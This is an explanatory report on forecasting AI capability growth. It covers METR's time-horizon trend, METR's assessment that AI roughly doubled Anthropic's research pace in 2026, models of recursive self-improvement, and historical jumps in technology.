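The forecasters added AI's contribution to AI research separately to every curve, including the one labelled exponential. titotal ran that part of the forecast backwards in time and found it implied that AI research was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated the gain from AI tools at 3% to 30%.

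To show how weakly the data constrain forecasts, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted almost equally well. One, the *AI 2027* formula with slightly different settings, gives an infinite time horizon by 2030. The other speeds up steadily and gives a horizon of a few months by then. titotal then drew six curves that someone could justify by weighting the data points differently. Their forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never.

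*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objected that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted that the accelerating curve was unjustified but argued that an imperfect model can still be useful. Lifland later treated the 10% figure as uncertain instead of fixed, which corrects one of the main problems.

titotal's criticism is strong against this particular formula, but it doesn't show that growth isn't accelerating. Epoch AI later found that several accelerating curves predicted new horizons well, so acceleration is a serious possibility. Its size and future course remain unclear.

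### What would settle it?

Curve-fitting can test forecasts that predict a nearby ceiling or a large rise. An S-curve that levels off at a time horizon of four hours fails once a model clearly exceeds four hours, and an accelerating curve fails if measured horizons fall well below it. Curve-fitting can't rule out a ceiling hundreds of times higher than today's horizon or show whether a recent acceleration will continue.

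Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticised Ge and colleagues for assuming that growth would slow just when they happened to be studying it. The United Nations has repeatedly made the same mistake with falling birth rates, as have official forecasters with solar power. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend. For a trend nobody understands, he suggested Lindy's law, which says to expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If a trend is a years old, the chance that it lasts another s years is

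a / (a + s)

Alexander dated the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old and gave a 22% chance that it would end within two years. But his rule measures a trend's age from its last change, and METR's trend changed in 2024. That makes the trend two years old and raises the chance of another change within two years to 50%. The rule doesn't predict whether progress would then slow down or speed up.

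A bend in METR's chart would not settle the question either, because the tasks themselves could cause it. Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty for AI may rise unusually steeply on longer tasks, which would make steady progress in ability look like a plateau. Plotting the models' estimated abilities alongside their time horizons would help show whether this was happening.

Evidence about what drives the growth can arrive before the curve bends. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* based its forecast of a slowdown on reinforcement learning's growing share of compute. Companies could confirm or refute that premise by publishing how they divide their compute. The case for lasting acceleration depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which researchers can also measure directly.

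## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because its researchers use AI. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind that estimate. Even if the estimate is right, the feedback may be only strong enough to sustain a faster pace of progress without continuing to increase it.

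### How a tool becomes a trend

Suppose a coding agent doubles the research a company gets done each month, but the agent never improves. Progress speeds up at first, and the company finds the easy ideas sooner. The remaining ideas take more work, so progress gradually returns to its old pace. The company ends up with a level jump, a fixed lead over where it would have been without the agent.

The outcome can be different if the research also improves the agent. A better agent gets more research done, which can make up for ideas becoming harder to find. A small extension of Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown shows when it does:

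growth rate of A = k · R^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of the company's algorithms, R is its research effort and k is a constant. As before, λ measures how much effort contributes to progress, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. To add the feedback, let AI's contribution to research grow with A:

R = N · A^φ

N stands for staff and computing power. If φ is 0.5, algorithms that are four times as efficient let the same staff and chips do twice as much research. The strength of the loop is

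r = φ · λ / β

As algorithms improve, a company needs more research effort to keep improving them at the same pace. In percentage terms, r is the share of that extra effort that better AI supplies. The table shows how long each doubling of A takes with fixed staff and computing power, if λ and β are both 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Strength r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Progress |
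|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Fades quickly |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | Fades slowly |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Holds steady |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | Accelerates |

With a strength of 1.5, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 41 months, so the formula must break down before then.

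Real companies keep adding staff and chips, which is how they kept progress steady before AI could help. If N keeps growing at its old rate and r is below 1, the pace rises and then settles at

new pace = old pace / (1 − r)

A feedback loop with a strength of 0.2 makes progress 25% faster while it lasts, and a strength of 0.5 doubles the pace. At a strength of 1 or above, the pace keeps rising.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

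METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary quoted by thezvi, the data Anthropic provided included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, counts of code changes, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

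METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. METR reached this conclusion despite disagreement among team members on some points, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

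The main public evidence is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores rose about as much in one year as in the previous two.

That comparison depends on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by the old pace of about 13.6 points a year. At that pace, the models should gain about 7 points in the six months after Mythos. At 1.9 times that pace, they should gain about 13. The difference is large enough to notice with scores from those later months, which the unreleased models provide.

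Anthropic uses more training compute every year, but that growth already contributed to the earlier pace. Compute could explain the change in pace only if it had started growing faster, and METR ruled that out.

### How firm is the doubling?

The figure of 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models. Its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Rodriguez, who covered the assessment for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described almost every result as close to two.

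When Toby Ord treated part of Mythos's lead as a one-off gain from a much larger training run, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez considered this the strongest objection she had seen.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would gain about 26 points in a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend when it appeared. Subtracting those points as a one-off gain leaves about 20, or about 1.5 times the old pace. This may subtract too much, because larger training runs also contributed to progress before October 2025. A fair comparison would remove the effect of scale from both periods.

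The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores are not the main reason for METR's conclusion, just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic did not redact. This is a reasonable defence of METR's judgement, but it gives outsiders no way to check whether Ord is right about the scores.

Lorica also reported that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. Catching up would matter for forecasts because it ends once a company reaches the front. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but according to Rodriguez, he was convinced after checking what he could with public data.

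The baseline is uncertain too. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. If Anthropic's normal pace were 16 points a year instead of 13.6, the same recent progress would be 1.6 times the normal pace.

The AECI also covers only work that is easy to check, so it may overstate how much AI has improved at research. In METR's separate tests that November, models could not design useful evaluations. But the index might also miss some progress. METR pointed out that scores in mathematics had barely accelerated, even though AI had begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

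### The evidence outsiders cannot see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings relied on the redacted material, but it could not publish that material.

The published case may therefore be weaker than the one METR saw. Rodriguez reported that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. But METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

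Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

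METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its judgement deserves more weight than a company's claim about itself, but less than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's best guess was that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration, though it described this percentage as very uncertain. Given the 1.9 figure, an 80% share means that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

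Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The part METR could share relies largely on ruling out other explanations. Rodriguez said a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Staff also described how AI had changed their work. One researcher said teams had found very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

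Rodriguez also pointed out that the acceleration began in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. This timing is weak evidence that AI was the cause, because METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. AI therefore explains the start of the acceleration less well than any later period.

Anthropic also reports that the share of research led by Claude, with people supervising, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the figures are not independent. They also measure who does the research, not how fast it goes. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

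In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked out what a doubling would require. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She estimated 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

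Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the standard economic formula multiplies their square roots, so doubling the output of new ideas requires labour to become four times as fast, and tripling it requires nine times. Ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so the boost has to keep growing. Cotra estimated that labour would need to be perhaps ten times as fast by October 2026.

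She meant that every researcher would think, read, write and do everything else ten times as fast. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten rarely does ten times as much useful work as one person.

Her reasoning can also run forwards. If algorithms supplied a share s of the old progress, and AI makes labour L times as fast, the immediate effect is

new pace / old pace = 1 − s + s · √L

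Values of s from one half to two-thirds reproduce her estimate of 2.5 to 3 times for algorithms.

| Speed-up of all research labour | Immediate speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 6 times | 1.7 to 2.0 times |
| 9 times | 2.0 to 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

Anthropic's staff did report a speed-up of this size. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company. The match with Cotra's ten times may be a coincidence.

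Other estimates are lower. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The median estimate of the speedup was threefold, but METR expected speed gains to overstate gains in value. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as fast at everything. By Cotra's reasoning, even that speedup would be too little to double overall progress.

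Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tried to infer the gain from output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if each line was as useful as before. Colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. The developers Demirer and colleagues studied wrote 17 times as much code but published only 1.3 times as many releases, which is a reason for caution about inferring output from lines of code.

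Cotra's square-root formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If labour and experiments were instead as hard to substitute for each other as code and human effort are in Demirer and colleagues' model of software production, with equal weight on each, even unlimited labour would raise the output of new ideas by only 26%. In that case, AI could not have doubled Anthropic's pace by adding labour unless it also made experiments cheaper or better chosen. If METR is right to attribute the doubling to AI, a shortage of experiments must limit progress much less than this calculation implies.

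### Anthropic's own assessments

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra's account of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion on this question. METR objected to the small sample used in a staff survey and to the survey's framing, and said the company had not considered that research might speed up greatly before AI fully automated it.

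In August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research but did not believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Its public risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reported that METR's analysis of the company's private numbers produced a figure of 1.97. The public statement was accurate but gave little indication of how close the figure was to 2.

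In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

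Anthropic still did not consider the threshold met in September. According to thezvi, that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety and capability report that accompanies the model) estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. By early November, the company was warning investors that it might soon reach the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* also reported that Anthropic admitted it had not always recognised major accelerations immediately.

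Anthropic changed its position five days after METR's report. In a filing of 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, in a system card from the day before, the company had said it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, met the threshold, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

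The filing replaces Anthropic's more cautious position of August and September, but it adds little independent support for METR's estimate, because it rests partly on a forecast and Anthropic had not published the data behind it. McCandlish promised a separate report with the company's own analysis of its pace.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

A doubling of the pace does not mean that progress will keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of economic models to examine the conditions under which it would. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build its successor.

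In their models, the outcome depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose a 1% gain in capability makes research labour 0.8% more productive, and the links from productivity to research output and from output to the next model's capability also have elasticities of 0.8. The product is about 0.5, so each round of improvement produces a following round about half as large. Because the elasticities are multiplied, one low value can keep the product low even if the others are high.

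Cunningham and colleagues also distinguished narrow ability, such as optimising benchmarks for AI research, from broader ability at economically valuable work. A company could improve quickly at narrow tasks without getting much better at broader work. METR's figure for well-specified tasks might reflect this kind of narrow improvement.

Using existing data, they roughly estimated that the feedback was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although it seemed to be getting stronger. Their paper is dated 15 September, seven weeks before METR's assessment, so the estimate could not include Anthropic's internal results.

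The two findings can both be true. Cotra estimates that a lasting doubling of overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to a loop strength of 0.6 to 0.67 in the simple model above. METR's lower figure of 1.3 would give a strength between 0.3 and 0.4, and its higher figure of 3 would give one between 0.75 and 0.8. All of these strengths are below 1, even if AI caused the whole acceleration.

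Ramez Naam's estimate, also from September, is harder to reconcile with METR's. He argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If "stronger" refers to r, then r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, which would eventually make algorithms improve only 11% to 25% faster. Overall progress would speed up even less, so AI alone could not explain even METR's lower figure of 1.3. Naam's estimate predates METR's evidence too.

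But these conversions assume that the pace has settled, and one year is too short to show that. A loop with a strength of 1.5 would also reach a twofold pace before speeding up further. A weaker loop could reach the same pace briefly if researchers adopted good agents all at once, then slow down as ideas became harder to find. A trend with a single break in October 2025 fits any of these possibilities.

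METR looked for obstacles that might weaken the loop, including shortages of data, new algorithms, and compute for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months and saw a significant risk of faster acceleration. It had little confidence in this result because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

Separate estimates of each link would be more informative than another year of benchmark scores. Cunningham and colleagues listed measurements that AI companies could make and share for this purpose. METR saw Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, headcount and training compute, the kinds of figures needed to estimate r, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of what it provided. METR's assessment also covers only one company.

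## How should a forecast treat a jump?

After a jump in AI capability, a forecaster should usually assume that the whole gain will last, but raise the expected pace of later progress only a little. A single high reading is weak evidence of a faster trend because measurement errors are so large. But in other technologies, jumps have often coincided with changes in the long-run pace, so forecasters should still take the possibility of lasting faster growth seriously. Early in 2026, forecasters who stayed close to the old trend underestimated progress, and some who then raised their forecasts may have raised them too much.

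### Steady growth from separate advances

Engineers built computers first from relays, then from vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improved quickly for a while and then ran into limits, but together they produced decades of roughly exponential growth. Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, describes the best-known part of that growth. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, noted that hard drives also improved exponentially, although their performance depends on different physics.

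A simple model shows how S-curves can add up to a steady exponential. Let each advance eventually add G doublings, with a new advance every D months and s setting how gradually its gain comes in. Then

log₂ y(t) = sum over k of G · σ((t − k·D) / s)

with the same σ as in METR's curve. The doubling time averages D / G. With a fourfold gain (G = 2) every 14 months, the average is seven months, but the pace at any moment depends on how much the advances overlap.

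| Time for an advance to go from 10% to 90% of its gain | Fastest doubling time | Slowest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 28 months | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 14 months | 5.8 months | 8.7 months |
| 7 months | 3.2 months | 33 months |

The individual S-curves are not visible in the total when the advances overlap heavily, but progress comes in bursts when they barely overlap. In the bottom row, a forecaster who measured growth over six months could get a doubling time anywhere from about 4 to 20 months, although the long-run trend had not changed.

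In this model, steady exponential growth requires advances to keep arriving at the same rate and to keep multiplying the horizon by the same factor. If the gap between advances stretches to 28 months, or each advance brings only a twofold gain, the average doubling time lengthens to 14 months. Equal proportional gains also mean ever larger absolute gains. A fourfold gain adds three minutes to a one-minute horizon and 48 hours to a 16-hour one.

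If advances start to arrive more often, growth speeds up. Farmer and Lafond cited long-run studies of computing that found faster-than-exponential improvement, and suggested that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps to help predict whether AI would have them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarised the results for 38 trends. The group measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level.

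Ten events clearly put some trend more than 100 years ahead, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Another five clearly put a trend 10 to 100 years ahead. The group also counted 48 less certain cases, in which the earlier trend was too noisy or too short for the jump to be remarkable.

About 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one very large jump. That share is an upper limit, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends in the hope of finding such a jump. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share would be 8%. Even in AI Impacts' sample, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance of a very large jump in any given year, though such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress.

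By this standard, the first reasoning models were a small step, with an initial lead on the ECI worth about nine months of progress at the old pace. But the standard is hard to meet in a field that moves this fast. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a jump worth ten years of progress would lengthen it more than 100,000-fold.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve a forecaster expected. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. Grace noticed that warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Claude Mythos Preview's five-month lead is similarly measured against a straight-line continuation of Anthropic's earlier progress.

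An AI forecaster can learn more from what happened after the jumps. In 1987, a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductivity, the conduction of electricity without resistance, from around 30 kelvin to over 90. By 1988, related materials had reached about 125, and the record kept rising. By many measures, though, shipbuilders took about 40 years to launch a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. The Egyptians built five pyramids in about a century, each taller than the last, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

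Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She concluded that further fast progress is much more likely after a jump, but called this a quick observation that needed checking.

The finding is a good reason to take a possible change of pace seriously, but it does not mean that 14 out of 15 jumps lead to faster progress. The trends averaged more than two jumps each, counting the uncertain ones, so there were about 80 jumps or more. Most of them could have happened without any change of pace, so a forecaster can't infer from the finding how likely a change is after any particular jump.

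Some jumps came from gradual progress crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly far enough to cross the ocean. Grace thought an observer could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles by tracking rocket speeds. Coding agents may have crossed this kind of threshold in late 2025, when steady gains in reliability made many longer jobs worth delegating. In such cases, the underlying trend is a better guide to the next year than the jump.

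The few AI trends that Grace described were smooth. Chess programs improved so regularly that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition much more accurate in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond's model gives a more exact rule for what to do after a jump. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

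y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. To forecast τ years ahead, they took the latest value and added τ times the average yearly change over the past m years.

Forecasters more often fit a straight line and treat any departure from it as temporary. If the line predicts a horizon of 8 hours and a new model reaches 16, their forecast for the following year changes little. A forecaster who uses a random walk instead treats the jump as permanent and starts the next forecast from 16 hours.

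The expected pace changes much less. If m is five years, one extra doubling raises the estimated pace by 0.2 doublings per year, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to about 6.3 months. The forecaster therefore treats a surprise almost entirely as a jump in level, and needs several more surprises in the same direction before predicting a much faster trend.

The typical forecast error in the logarithm is

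K · √(τ + τ²/m)

when K is known, and somewhat larger when the forecaster has to estimate K from a few years of data. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated pace, and it dominates once the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back. For transistors, where costs fell by about 39% a year and K was 0.24, five years of data give a typical error of a factor of 1.3 one year ahead and 3.7 ten years ahead. Over those ten years, the expected fall in cost is about 150-fold, so the forecast is still useful.

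Farmer and Lafond tested the method on records for 53 technologies, making forecasts from past dates using only the data up to each date. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on five years of past changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew roughly as the model predicted, once they allowed for the fact that unusually good years tend to follow one another. Trends sometimes broke, but not sharply or often enough to make forecasting impossible.

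The test probably makes trends look somewhat more dependable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement over their full records. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones those would be.

They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. They fitted K = 0.02 + 0.76 · r, where r is the yearly rate of improvement in natural logarithms. A horizon that doubles every seven months has r = 1.19, so K would be about 0.92. In an ordinary year, the horizon would end up above or below the forecast by a factor of about 2.5.

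With that much noise, even two years of fast growth prove little. If a horizon doubles every four months for two years, it ends up about six times longer than if it had doubled every seven months. A two-year forecast based on five years of data is typically off by a factor of 4.7, so the fast growth since 2024 would be fairly ordinary chance variation.

This calculation extrapolates the relationship beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data, and applies it to a measure that isn't a cost. But METR's record has been about as uneven as the calculation implies, with a large jump to GPT-4, a year of little growth and then very fast growth.

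### One more step, or a break?

If reasoning models are one more step in a long series, a forecaster should use the average pace of progress across many steps. If reasoning models broke the old trend, the pace since 2024 is the better guide.

Past progress in algorithms seems to have come mostly from a few large steps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much various changes to pretraining reduced the compute needed for a given result. Most of the innovations tested brought small gains, and together they raised training efficiency less than tenfold. A few others, whose benefits grow with compute, accounted for 88% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute. If the total improvement were 10,000-fold, those few would account for a factor of about 3,300 and everything else for a factor of three. The 88% figure is extrapolated from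 smaller experiments to the much larger training runs of 2023.

That finding seems to conflict with studies that found smooth progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites earlier work by Grace, who found that algorithms in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical software tended to improve in small increments, forming fairly smooth curves over several years.

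A few big ideas can still produce a smooth curve if their benefits arrive gradually. Suppose a new design doubles efficiency for every tenfold increase in compute, and a company's compute grows fivefold a year. That one idea then improves efficiency by about 60% a year for as long as compute keeps growing at that rate.

Reasoning training may work the same way, since Khatri and colleagues found that a larger base model gained more from reinforcement learning. If so, some of the gains will continue as long as companies keep training larger models, even after the easy growth described by the catch-up argument ends.

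The strongest evidence for a break is how long the fast pace has lasted. A single step worth nine months of progress should have finished long ago, yet the ECI frontier was still rising at about 14 points a year in mid-2026, roughly twice the old rate. Either reasoning training is still producing gains or further advances have followed it more quickly than before. Both possibilities favour forecasting the faster pace for the next year. The pace could last beyond that if new methods are arriving more quickly, but gains from reasoning training alone would eventually run out.

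### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster starts from a 16-hour horizon and considers three doubling times. The long-run pace of seven months gets a weight of 25%, a four-month pace gets 50%, and an accelerating field with a 2.5-month doubling time gets 25%. After six months, the predicted horizons are

16 · 2^(6/7) = 29 hours, 16 · 2^(6/4) = 45 hours and 16 · 2^(6/2.5) = 84 hours.

METR then tests a new model and gets 45 hours, exactly what the four-month pace predicts. To update the weights, the forecaster needs to know how likely that reading was under each prediction. Let one standard deviation of measurement error be a factor of two, which is about what the 5-to-66-hour interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies. If d is the number of doublings between the reading and a prediction, then

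new weight ∝ old weight · e^(−d²/2)

The reading is 0.64 doublings above the slow prediction, so the forecaster multiplies the slow prediction's weight by 0.81. It is 0.9 doublings below the fast prediction, so the forecaster multiplies that prediction's weight by 0.67. After rescaling to total 100%, the weights are about 23%, 57% and 19%. The forecast has barely changed after six months of waiting and an expensive evaluation.

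The table gives the results for other readings, each of which matches one of the three predictions exactly.

| Reading | Seven months | Four months | 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 29 hours after six months | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| 45 hours after six months | 23% | 57% | 19% |
| 84 hours after six months | 12% | 51% | 38% |
| 128 hours after a year | 17% | 76% | 8% |

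The four-month pace would still be the most likely of the three after a reading of 84 hours, even though that reading would make headlines as a fivefold increase in half a year. Measurement error could easily push a reading that far above what the four-month pace predicts.

These figures depend on the initial 16 hours being exact. If that starting value has an independent error of the same size, the 45-hour reading moves the weights only to 24%, 54% and 22%. Random variation in progress itself, as in Farmer and Lafond's model, would weaken the evidence further.

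Waiting a year instead of six months doubles the gap between the predictions, which helps tell them apart as much as taking four independent readings at six months would. But testing four models on the same tasks does not give independent readings, because any error in the tasks affects all four.

A one-off jump makes the problem harder because it can look like a faster pace for more than a year, as in cases A and B at the start.

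Some other observations would separate the possibilities sooner:

- METR could run models released a year or more apart on one new set of tasks, so that errors shared by all the models cancel out.
- A second set of tasks, written by different people in a different field, would have more independent errors.
- The 80% horizon is shorter, so more of the available tasks are long enough to measure it.
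- After an unusually large model causes a jump, the next models of ordinary size show whether the rest of the company's work has sped up too.
- Companies could report how fast their reinforcement learning compute is growing and how much capability each increase buys. A slowdown there would be visible before the horizon bent.

### How real forecasts fared

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled that early in the year he had thought scaling up reinforcement learning might produce a jump, and that an eight-hour horizon by August had seemed plausible. GPT-5 reached only 2.3 hours. He estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without a very large jump. Claude Opus 4.6 probably reached eight hours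 about six months after GPT-5.

Ajeya Cotra made the opposite mistake. On 14 January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours, that implies a doubling time of about 5.6 months. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th was around 40.

That range was too narrow to cover measurement error alone, let alone uncertainty about the pace of progress. With a measurement error of a factor of two, readings around a true value of 24 hours would have a 20th percentile of about 13 hours and an 80th of about 43.

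By 5 March, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Her guess implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months from February.

She was probably right that 24 hours was too low, but she may have corrected too far. The latest models can reportedly complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. If that second-hand figure is accurate, the horizon is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. She had been careful not to take the 12-hour measurement literally. Her new guess also relied on agents that had written large programs from precise instructions, which may have made them look better at ordinary tasks than they were.

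Cotra also suggested that the time horizon may stop being meaningful for tasks that take several weeks. People usually divide such work into smaller pieces, so an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on much larger projects. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing a project well is itself a long task. If it worked even in part, AI could become much more useful without another jump in what a single agent can do.

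A forecast can be far off when it estimates the pace of progress from a narrow record, as one of Cotra's older forecasts did. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quoted a review of long-range forecasts by Cotra and by the researcher Tom Davidson. Both had been close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computation, but they had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement. According to the review, Cotra's figure came mainly from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which measured progress by how little computation researchers needed to match one image-recognition network.

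The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more publicly than most forecasters. In December 2025, eight months after publishing *AI 2027*, the group moved its dates later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The group then moved its dates earlier three times in 2026.

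*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gave new dates for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved those dates again in August. The table shows the median dates for two of the forecasters.

| Forecast | Assumed pace | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
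|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Horizon doubles every 5.5 months | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | A mix of horizon, coding speed-up and revenue | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Opus 4.6 changed Kokotajlo's estimates of both how fast AI was improving and how far it had to go. The model impressed him enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That is 1.6 fewer doublings, which at his new pace accounts for about six months of a revision of roughly a year and a half.

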